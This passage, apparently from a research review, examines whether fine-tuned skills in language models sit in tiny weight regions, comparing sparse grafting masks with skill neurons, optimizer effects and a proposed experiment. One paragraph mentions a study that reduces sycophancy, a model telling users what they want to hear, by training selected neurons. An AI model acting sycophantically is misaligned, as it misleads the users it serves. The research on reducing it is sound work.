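One weight in ten thousand is enough to recover about nine-tenths of the gain, and the rest is spread more widely. On QNLI, a region ten times as large raises accuracy from 84.7% to 86.0%, and one a hundred times as large raises it to 86.5%. The last 1.5 points of the gain depend on changes among the other 99% of weights.

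Harder training conditions require somewhat larger regions. When Panigrahi and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 examples per label, they used regions of 0.03%. These scored 88.9% on QNLI, compared with 91.8% for the fine-tuned model.

### Is the choice of weights special?

The most obvious alternative to a learned mask is to copy the weights that moved most during fine-tuning. This works much worse when few weights are copied, so how far a weight moves is a poor guide to its importance for the task.

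The Fisher masks overlap with the learned ones by 7.6% to 9.2% on three of the tasks and by 11.4% on QQP, measured as the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Two random masks of this size would overlap by about 0.005%, so the measured overlap is more than a thousand times what would be expected by chance, although Panigrahi and colleagues call it minimal.

The SST-2 result is the hardest to reconcile with a claim of localization. An overlap of 9.2% means the two masks share about 17% of their weights, yet the Fisher mask recovers 90% of the gain. Either the shared weights account for most of that gain, or several different small regions can carry the skill. On QNLI, where the Fisher mask recovers only 39%, the choice of weights matters far more. Panigrahi and colleagues mention that regions learned from different training sets for the same task overlap heavily,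 which suggests stability, but they give no figure.

Training only the biases works well, as BitFit shows, but grafting them from a fully fine-tuned model fails to transfer the skill, even though there are about ten times as many biases as weights in a learned region. Full fine-tuning therefore may not store a skill in a given set of weights, even if training those weights alone can teach the model that skill.

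The learned regions pass both tests. Training only the weights in the region, starting from their pre-trained values, gives 87.4% on QNLI, better than the graft and close to full fine-tuning.

The region holds a change to the model rather than a self-contained skill. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside a region to zero instead of their pre-trained values, the model failed even if the region included 90% of all weights. The few thousand grafted weights must therefore redirect abilities the pre-trained model already has.

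### Where the selected weights are

For most tasks, though not AG News, the selected weights are concentrated in the middle layers. Most are in three places: the value matrices in attention, which determine what information one position passes to another; the first feedforward matrix, which contains the neurons' input weights; and the LayerNorm parameters, which rescale and shift hidden states. The selected LayerNorm weights are spread evenly across the layers.

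He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, repeated the localization on RoBERTa-base with a simpler formula. They dropped the starting mask and added a penalty on the mask's size:

$$\min_S\; L\big(\theta_{\text{pre}} + \sigma(S) \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})\big) + \lambda\,\|\sigma(S)\|_1$$

They then rounded each $\sigma(S_i)$ to 0 or 1. Regions containing 1% of the weights recovered 99% of fine-tuned performance over twelve tasks. Selecting the weights that changed most during fine-tuning worked best with regions of 5% to 10%.

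He and colleagues describe their regions as lying predominantly in LayerNorm. This must mean that the mask selects a much larger share of the LayerNorm weights than of the weights in other components. LayerNorm weights can't make up most of a 1% region, because RoBERTa-base has only about 38,000 of them and the region contains roughly a million weights.

### The result depends on how the model was trained

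Sparse grafts exist in models fine-tuned with SGD, but Panigrahi and colleagues found no good ones when they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. The two optimizers reached similar accuracy, so the difference is in how they spread the changes across the weights.

A likely reason is how each algorithm sets its step size. SGD moves a weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW also divides by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as the others. If two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.001, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far, and AdamW moves both about equally. AdamW therefore spreads the learned change over many weights, and copying a few thousand of them transfers little of it.

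Sparse grafts returned when training penalized the total distance that the weights move, which discourages small changes of little use. Training on eight tasks at once with AdamW also produced localized skills, without any penalty. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that having to do well on several tasks helps keep a model's skills separate.

This dependence limits what a grafting region can show. If the same model can learn the same task equally well with or without a sparse region, the region is a property of one training run, not of the task or the pre-trained model.

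### Other tasks and other data

In the model trained on eight tasks with SGD, the regions for different tasks overlapped little, though the overlap was somewhat greater for similar tasks, such as SST-2 and another review dataset. Grafting one task's region mostly helped that task and similar ones. The low overlap depends partly on the search method, since overlap rose when the searches for all the tasks started from the same set of weights, those that had changed most in training.

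Grafted models were also better calibrated: their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. On sentence-pair tasks, the average gap between the two fell from 13.2 to 3.6 percentage points. Some grafted models were also more accurate on unfamiliar data. A model fine-tuned on QNLI scored 62.1% on SNLI, another inference dataset, while its grafted version scored 80.1%. When the new data resembled the old, as with SST-2 and IMDB, grafting gave little or no advantage.

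### Do such small regions exist in larger generative models?

The 2023 result has held up for small classifiers, but the evidence from larger generative models is mostly indirect. Panigrahi and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2, a generative model, but used it for classification. It needed regions containing 0.05% of its weights, five times the share that RoBERTa needed.

He et al. scaled up to GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They learned one region for each of three fine-tuned versions and copied all three regions into a single model. The merged model averaged 36.7% on three tests, compared with 41.1% for the separate models. They conclude that tiny regions can hold skills even for complex generative tasks, but the scores are too low to support this strongly. On MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, the fine-tuned model scored 27.3% and the merged one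 24.7%.

#### Copying neurons and channels

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the closest thing to a graft in modern models. They copied the weights of whole neurons or attention heads, instead of single weights, from instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters into the corresponding base models. They scored each neuron or head by how far copying it moved the base model's hidden state towards the direction associated with following a given instruction, such as writing only in capitals.

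Copying the best neurons restored much of the ability to follow an instruction, and usually worked best for the instruction used to select them. Copying the attention heads that looked most important from their activations restored little, although disabling those heads did serious damage. The neurons chosen by their weights were mostly in early layers, and the two rankings had limited overlap.

These regions are small, but not as small as those in RoBERTa. In one comparison, Sun and colleagues copied 2,000 neurons, which in the 3-billion-parameter model contain about 18 million weights, or 0.6% of the total. They studied only six kinds of instruction, chosen because the direction was clear enough to use, so the results may not extend to instructions that a model represents less clearly.

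Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had less success with a transfer in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*. They tried to restore multilingual science skills to a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had lost them in mathematical training. They selected 4.73% of the weights, based on how much activations differed between this model and a general-purpose donor, and moved them 40% of the way towards the donor's values. Accuracy in nine languages rose from 12.3% to 16.0%, compared with 25.5% for the donor.

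Even that partial recovery is hard to interpret. The science questions come from GPQA and have four options each, so the donor did no better than guessing. Scores far below 25% suggest that the mathematical model often failed to give a usable answer, and the copied weights may have restored some ability to format answers correctly rather than any knowledge of science.

#### When random weights do nearly as well

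In larger regions, randomly chosen weights can recover much of the improvement from fine-tuning. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Keeping the fine-tuned values of a chosen set of attention weights recovered 48% to 82% of the improvement in loss, depending on the setting. Random sets of the same size recovered 26% to 61%.

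*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) found no clear advantage in training the modules associated with a skill over training an equal number of random ones. That result concerns where a model can learn, and the experiments with biases show that this is a separate question from where ordinary fine-tuning stores what the model learned.

Location does seem to matter in at least one coarse kind of graft. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) copied spans of layers from models trained for reasoning into instruction-tuned models. Mathematical performance improved on average, and the models still solved more of the problems they could solve before the graft than they did with grafts from elsewhere in the network.

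#### Sparse changes in reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning of large models usually changes most of their weights, but not all of the changes help. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that returning 20% of the weights in a fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to their earlier values improved its performance. The other 80% kept their new values, whereas a sparse graft keeps the new values of only a small fraction of the weights.

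By contrast, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and found that it had changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights. Training just those weights from the start gave equal or better results. The changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices but hardly touched LayerNorm, unlike the grafting regions in RoBERTa.

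Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Large models usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. A change of 0.0001 therefore alters a weight of 0.02 but not a weight of 1. LayerNorm's scaling weights are often close to 1, which may be why they appear not to change. In a 30-billion-parameter model, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that a training step changed almost every weight in the full-precision copy but fewer than 1% in the bfloat16 copy.

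The number of weights that change in training also depends on the optimizer. In *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning with AdamW changed about 9% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, while SGD changed about 0.01%. The two trained models averaged 55.6% and 55.8%, respectively, on mostly mathematical tests. Copying the weights that SGD changed into the original model would reproduce the trained model almost exactly, so those weights already form a sparse graft. Panigrahi and colleagues reported a graft of the same size, 0.01% of the weights, for RoBERTa.

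This striking parallel needs two qualifications. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 0.01% is about 800,000 weights, scattered across all the layers. The main comparison is between training algorithms rather than with the model before training, so it doesn't show how much skill those weights added. A more direct test of the 2023 result would be to fine-tune one large model on the same data with SGD and with AdamW, then learn masks for both versions.

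## Neurons and masks compared

Panigrahi and colleagues object that skill neurons don't show where a skill is in the model's weights, because a neuron's activation depends on the input and on many parameters outside the neuron. In RoBERTa-base's tenth layer, the activation depends on 769 of the neuron's own parameters (its input weights and bias) and on about 66 million parameters earlier in the network, excluding token embeddings. Training could make the neuron more predictive by changing any of them.

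Wang and colleagues partly anticipated this. They define a neuron by its weights because they want to know how skills are distributed among parameters, so a list of skill neurons identifies specific weights. But they choose the neurons by their activations, which don't show how much of the activation is due to the neuron's weights and how much to its input.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, which are 1 and 0.4 on positive reviews and 1 and −0.4 on negative ones. The neuron's weights are 0.5 and 0.1, its bias is zero, and its activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged.

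| Change | Activation on positive reviews | Activation on negative reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Raise the neuron's second weight to 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Double the neuron's second input | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Raise the neuron's bias to 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

Changing the weight and changing the input have the same effect on the activations, so the activations alone can't show which one happened, but a mask over the weights could.

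The masks used by Panigrahi and colleagues also have a limitation. A mask shows which weight changes are enough to perform the task when the rest of the model keeps its pre-trained values, but not what computation the resulting model carries out. Their own results illustrate this for models trained on QNLI and tested on SNLI sentence pairs in which one sentence either entails or contradicts the other. The table gives accuracy in percent.

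| Model | QNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 88.0 | 62.1 |
| BitFit | 87.8 | 57.4 |
| Graft of the learned region | 84.7 | 80.1 |
| Training only the learned region | 87.4 | 66.4 |

The last two models differ from the pre-trained model in exactly the same weights, but their SNLI scores are almost 14 points apart, although the retrained model's score varied widely (standard deviation 7.1). Knowing which weights changed is therefore not enough to know what the model learned.

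The grafted model doesn't fully reproduce the fine-tuned model's behaviour either. On QNLI the two give the same answer 88.9% of the time, and the grafted model's accuracy is 3.3 points lower. So on about 7.2% of all examples, the grafted model must be wrong where the fine-tuned model is right. On about 3.9% it must be right where the fine-tuned model is wrong, which is about a third of the fine-tuned model's errors.

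### What each method selects

| | Skill neurons | Grafting region |
|---|---|---|
| Selected items | Existing neurons | Changes to individual weights |
| Model studied | Frozen, with a tuned prompt | Fully fine-tuned |
| Basis for selection | How well activations predict labels | How much the changes reduce the loss |
| Main test | Accuracy lost when noise disturbs the neurons | Accuracy recovered when the changes are copied |

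A mask can select only weights that training changed. In a prompt-tuned model, where all the weights are frozen, there would be nothing to graft, even if the model did the task well. The noise test, however, can show that a model depends on a neuron that training never changed. If a skill relies on existing neurons and a few new weight changes, the two methods could therefore produce very different but correct lists.

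The lists also differ greatly in size. A RoBERTa-base neuron has 1,537 parameters, so the graft's 8,500 weights are equivalent to fewer than six neurons. In their pruning experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the top 2% of neurons in nine layers active. These neurons number about 553 and have about 850,000 parameters, a hundred times as many as the graft.

A graft may still affect more than six neurons. If all 8,500 weights were input weights of feedforward neurons, they could cover every input weight of 11 neurons or a single weight in each of 8,500 neurons, almost a quarter of the total. The two sizes also measure different things, since the 850,000 parameters are pre-trained values that stay in use, while the 8,500 are changes to an otherwise unchanged model.

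### How a graft can change an activation

Before the activation function, neuron $i$ computes $z_i = x \cdot K_i + b_{1,i}$. Suppose a graft changes the neuron's input weights by $\Delta K_i$, its bias by $\Delta b_{1,i}$ and the hidden state that reaches it by $\Delta x$. Then $z_i$ changes by

$$\Delta z_i = \Delta K_i \cdot x + K_i \cdot \Delta x + \Delta b_{1,i} + \Delta K_i \cdot \Delta x$$

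The last term multiplies two changes together, so it is negligible if both are small. To first order, the activation changes by

$$\Delta a_i \approx f'(z_i)\,\big(\Delta K_i \cdot x + K_i \cdot \Delta x + \Delta b_{1,i}\big)$$

where $f'(z_i)$ is the slope of the activation function. The terms with $\Delta K_i$ and $\Delta b_{1,i}$ come from changes to the neuron itself. The term $K_i \cdot \Delta x$ comes from changes elsewhere, for instance in attention's value matrices, a LayerNorm or neurons in lower layers.

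Prompt tuning and adapter tuning can change activations only through $K_i \cdot \Delta x$. BitFit can also use $\Delta b_{1,i}$, and full fine-tuning can use every term.

Predictivity depends on how far apart the activations are for the two labels. Let $\delta$ again be the difference between the average hidden states on positive and negative reviews. If the slope is similar for both labels, the gap between the neuron's average activations changes by about

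$$f'(z_i)\,\big(\Delta K_i \cdot \delta + K_i \cdot \Delta\delta\big)$$

The bias drops out because it shifts both averages and the neuron's baseline by the same amount. Changing the bias can still make a neuron predictive by moving $z_i$ to a different part of the activation function. For example, a neuron whose $z_i$ is always strongly negative has an activation near zero on every review, and a higher bias could bring $z_i$ into the range where the activation varies.

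The formula also suggests why a small graft can have a large effect. A grafted weight in the first feedforward matrix directly changes one neuron. But in RoBERTa, a LayerNorm comes just before the feedforward network, and each of its scaling weights multiplies one of the 768 inputs to all 3,072 neurons in the layer. Changing one such weight by $\Delta g$ changes neuron $i$ by

$$\Delta z_i = K_{ij}\,n_j\,\Delta g$$

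where $n_j$ is the normalized value that the weight multiplies. One grafted number thus adjusts a whole layer of neurons, which would otherwise take thousands of weight changes.

### Three hypotheses

The two sets of findings could fit together in at least three ways, which a real model could combine. The mask may retune skill neurons by changing their input weights or biases. It may instead redirect information to skill neurons whose weights stay the same. Or the grafted model may reach the same answers largely without the neurons that prompt tuning identified.

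#### Position in the network

The most predictive neurons tend to be in the upper layers, while the grafted weights are mostly in the middle layers. This favours redirection over retuning, since middle-layer weights can change the inputs to neurons above them but not those neurons' own weights.

This is only modest evidence, though, because the layer positions of skill neurons come from prompt-tuned models, and AG News is an exception to the pattern for grafts. If neurons in the upper layers merely reflect an answer computed in lower layers, they would be predictive whichever route the graft used.

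#### Type of weight

Many of the grafted weights are in the first feedforward matrix, which contains the neurons' input weights. This is weak evidence of retuning, because the matrix is so large that even a random region would have many weights there.

| Component | Share of the weights available for grafting | Expected number in a random region of 8,500 |
|---|---|---|
| First feedforward matrix | 33% | 2,830 |
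| Value matrices | 8.3% | 710 |
| LayerNorm | 0.04% | 4 |

For LayerNorm, by contrast, almost any noticeable concentration is far above chance. Both LayerNorm and the value matrices can change a neuron's input without changing the neuron itself, which again fits redirection. The location of the feedforward weights would be more informative if we knew which neurons they belonged to, because the mask could be retuning neurons that never ranked near the top for predictivity.

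#### Biases

Models trained with BitFit rely on the skill neurons found by prompt tuning, yet grafting only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model fails. These results are compatible because full fine-tuning can distribute the changes needed for a task across other weights.

BitFit and full fine-tuning reach almost the same accuracy on QNLI, so different weight changes can produce similarly accurate models. Both models might still use the same neurons, as redirection would predict. The failed bias grafts can't settle this because they only show which changes are insufficient and don't identify the neurons the fully fine-tuned model uses.

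#### Similar tasks

Similar tasks have more similar neuron rankings and more overlap between their grafting regions. This could be because masks and skill neurons involve the same parts of the model, or only because each method responds to similarities between the datasets.

Some of the transfer between regions is hard to explain by shared skills. Panigrahi and colleagues found that the region for MRPC, a paraphrase task, helped with QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. But QQP's region didn't help with MRPC. QNLI's region also helped with QQP, presumably because both tasks include questions. The methods could therefore agree about which tasks are similar even if they selected none of the same weights.

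#### Interchangeable neurons

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga found redundancy among neurons, as did *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, which gives some support to the separate-routes hypothesis. Because so many neurons are predictive, a graft could improve performance through useful neurons that are not ranked among the most predictive.

The clues on balance favour redirection over retuning, but they say little about whether redirected information passes through the skill neurons or around them.

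### The closest direct comparisons

No published study appears to have measured how many grafted weights belong to skill neurons. Three studies make related comparisons with other units or other ways of choosing weights.

Jin and colleagues compared channels, the individual outputs of each module, in the mathematical and general-purpose versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They selected the 1% of channels whose activations differed most between the models and the 1% whose weights differed most. The two sets shared 3.8% to 5.6% of their channels, depending on the language and subject of the text, compared with 1% expected by chance.

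The overlap is several times what chance would produce, but about 95% of the channels with the largest activation differences were not among those with the largest weight differences. Redirection would produce this pattern, since changing a few weights can alter the activations of many later channels. However, the comparison doesn't involve a learned mask, and the size of a weight's change is a poor predictor of its importance in a graft. Jin and colleagues also didn't select channels by how well they predict a label.

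Jin and colleagues' results also illustrate the objection that activations depend on the input. The channels selected for mathematics and science overlapped by 67.6% when both texts were in English and by 80.9% when both were in Arabic. The channels selected for the same subject in the two languages overlapped by only about 26%. The channels therefore seem to depend more on the language of the text than on the subject, although Jin and colleagues interpret the low overlaps as evidence of separate abilities.

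*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* found even less connection between changes in activations and changes in weights. The study compared how much training changed each layer's activation patterns, relative to those of other layers, with how much it changed the layer's weights. Across twelve comparisons, the median rank correlation was −0.014.

But changes in activations were still useful for deciding which weights to copy. The researchers used them to choose spans covering 15% to 35% of a reasoning model's layers, and copying these spans raised accuracy on three mathematical tests by an average of 3.2 to 5.1 points. In all 18 combinations of model and test, this worked better than copying an equally wide span centred where the weights had changed most.

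This weakens the objection to activation-based methods, because changes in activations identified useful weights better than the size of the weight changes did. But the result is for a span of whole layers covering a third of a network, so it doesn't show whether the method would work for single neurons.

#### Masks over weights and masks over neurons

Researchers can also learn masks over whole neurons. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) used one framework to mask weights, neurons or layers. Unlike grafting, the framework sets the unselected parts to zero.

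In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) compared masks over weights with masks over neurons in GPT-2. They looked for the parts of the model needed for a small set of facts, such as that a house is a building. Their training objective rewards a mask if removing the parts it selects makes the model uncertain about those facts. It penalizes large masks and changes to the model's predictions on other facts and ordinary text.

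They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probabilities to the correct words. The first four rows give averages for seven sets of facts in the smallest GPT-2, and the last row covers three of those sets.

| | Mask over weights | Mask over neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of available weights removed | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| Rise in perplexity on the target facts | 590.9 | 715.9 |
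| Change in perplexity on other facts | −0.2 | +22.2 |
| Change in perplexity on ordinary text | +0.5 | +4.1 |
| Overlap between repeated searches | 3–4% | 34–44% |

Masking weights was more precise than removing neurons. Removing the selected neurons also damaged the model's knowledge of other facts, raising perplexity on them by more than the 8.3 caused by removing random neurons. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that neurons serve several purposes, so removing a whole neuron takes away more than the target facts.

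But the neuron masks were much more reproducible. Chance overlap would be about 0.6% for weights and 2.5% for neurons, by the earlier formula for random sets. Both observed overlaps exceed these levels, but repeated searches for the same facts still selected mostly different weights.

Three searches evidently found different sets of weights that the model used for the same facts. Removing only the few weights common to all three raised perplexity on those facts by just 7.9, compared with 379.1 for an average single mask. Removing all the weights selected by any of the three raised it by 1,984.4.

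These masks remove facts from a pre-trained model, whereas grafts add a skill from a fine-tuned one, so grafting regions may be more stable. But low overlap between a mask and a list of neurons would mean little if the mask also barely overlapped with a second mask for the same task.

### Training only selected neurons

Another way to connect neurons with weight changes is to choose some neurons and train only their weights. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) does this to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It uses classifiers trained on the internal features of Google's Gemma to select neurons in the model, then multiplies the gradient by 1 for those neurons' weights and by 0 for all others. For each selected neuron, it trains both sets of input weights and the output weights.

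Masking the gradients may not be enough to freeze the other weights. The paper uses AdamW with weight decay, which shrinks a weight even when its gradient is zero. Keeping the frozen weights fixed requires excluding them from weight decay or restoring them afterwards.

Results from this kind of training are mixed. According to *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), Xu and colleagues (2025) found that training only task-sensitive neurons worked better than full fine-tuning for machine translation. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Xu and colleagues' method needs a full fine-tuning run first, because it chooses neurons by comparing the model's representations before and after that run. It also describes a study by Mondal and colleagues (2025) that selected neurons for particular languages but saw limited gains. That study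 trained LoRA modules attached to the feedforward layers instead of the neurons' own weights.

The neurons are often selected by criteria other than how well they predict labels. *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning* selects neurons with stable activations, measured by the standard deviation divided by the mean. A skill neuron's activation has to differ between positive and negative reviews, so this criterion could exclude some of the best predictors. Ji and colleagues similarly train only their keystone neurons, which are highly active on every task, hoping to improve one ability while preserving others.

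The most relevant result is still from Leng and Xiong, who found that training selected neurons in Llama 2 worked far better than training random ones. Retuning influential neurons can therefore teach a model a task, but as with biases, full fine-tuning may work differently.

### An experiment to distinguish the hypotheses

The hypotheses lead to different predictions, which researchers could test by applying both methods to the same model and task. RoBERTa-base and QNLI would be a good choice because the gap between a learned graft and a random one is much larger on QNLI than on SST-2.

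The researchers would tune soft prompts on the pre-trained model and rank its neurons by predictivity. They would also fully fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples and learn a grafting region. Fine-tuning should use SGD because AdamW may not produce a good sparse graft.

The fine-tuned model has no soft prompt tokens. The researchers could instead compare activations at the mask token, which both models have, after checking that the neurons ranked highest at the soft prompt tokens are also predictive at the mask token.

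#### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measurement is the share of grafted weights in each layer's first feedforward matrix that belong to skill neurons. If the skill neurons are the top 2% in each layer (about 61 of 3,072), about 2% of these grafted weights would belong to them by chance, for example about 60 of 3,000.

Choosing the top 2% within each layer matters because it keeps chance overlap at 2%. If all the skill neurons were instead in the top four layers, where they made up 6% of the neurons, and only a tenth of the grafted feedforward weights were there, chance overlap would be 0.6%. An overlap of 2% would then be more than three times chance.

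The test should also account for grafted weights that cluster in the same neurons. If 200 of them belonged to a single neuron, that neuron alone could make the overlap look large. Repeatedly shuffling the skill-neuron labels among the neurons in each layer and recalculating the overlap would give the range expected by chance.

The overlap between masks and skill neurons could be statistically significant even if most of the neurons differed. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* reports a p-value of $2.4 \times 10^{-17}$ for the four neurons shared by its TriviaQA and BioASQ sets, but the other ten of the fourteen neurons appeared in only one set. Researchers should therefore also compare the overlap between masks and skill neurons with the overlap between repeated searches by the same method on new samples of training data.

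#### Following the effect of the graft

The next step would be to measure the skill neurons' predictivity before and after grafting, on examples not used to choose them. The exact formula for $\Delta z_i$ shows how much of any change comes from the neuron's own weights and how much from its input. A rise in predictivity would not by itself show that the model uses the neurons.

Two interventions could show whether the improvement depends on skill neurons. One is to repeat the graft but leave out the skill neurons' weights. The other is to run the pre-trained and grafted models on the same example and replace the skill neurons' activations in the grafted model with those from the pre-trained model. This undoes the graft's effect on those neurons without adding random noise. The controls would be other neurons matched for layer, activation and length of output vector.

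| Measurement | If the graft retunes skill neurons | If it redirects input to them | If it uses separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with grafted weights | Well above 2% | About 2% | About 2% |
| Predictivity after grafting | Rises, mainly through $\Delta K_i$ | Rises, mainly through $\Delta x$ | May or may not rise |
| Leaving out the grafted weights in skill neurons | Removes much of the improvement | Has little effect | Has little effect |
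| Restoring the skill neurons' earlier activations | Removes much of the improvement | Removes much of the improvement | Does no more harm than in control neurons |

The researchers should also add noise to skill neurons in the grafted and fully fine-tuned models, as Wang and colleagues did with other kinds of tuning. If the noise damaged the fully fine-tuned model unusually badly but not the grafted one, the graft would have recovered the accuracy but not the same dependence on skill neurons.

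Neither method requires much computing power. Wang and colleagues used about 1,000 GPU hours on consumer graphics cards for their whole study of seven tasks, and learning a mask takes only 100 training steps.

The same experiment could be run on newer models with a different formula. In the models that Zhao and colleagues studied, a neuron's activation is $(u_i \cdot h)\,\text{SiLU}(w_i \cdot h)$, and to first order it changes by

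$$\Delta a_i \approx \text{SiLU}(w_i \cdot h)\,(\Delta u_i \cdot h + u_i \cdot \Delta h) + (u_i \cdot h)\,\text{SiLU}'(w_i \cdot h)\,(\Delta w_i \cdot h + w_i \cdot \Delta h)$$

The terms with $\Delta u_i$ and $\Delta w_i$ measure retuning, and the terms with $\Delta h$ measure redirection. Retuning can now happen in either set of input weights, so the overlap test would have to count grafted weights in both.
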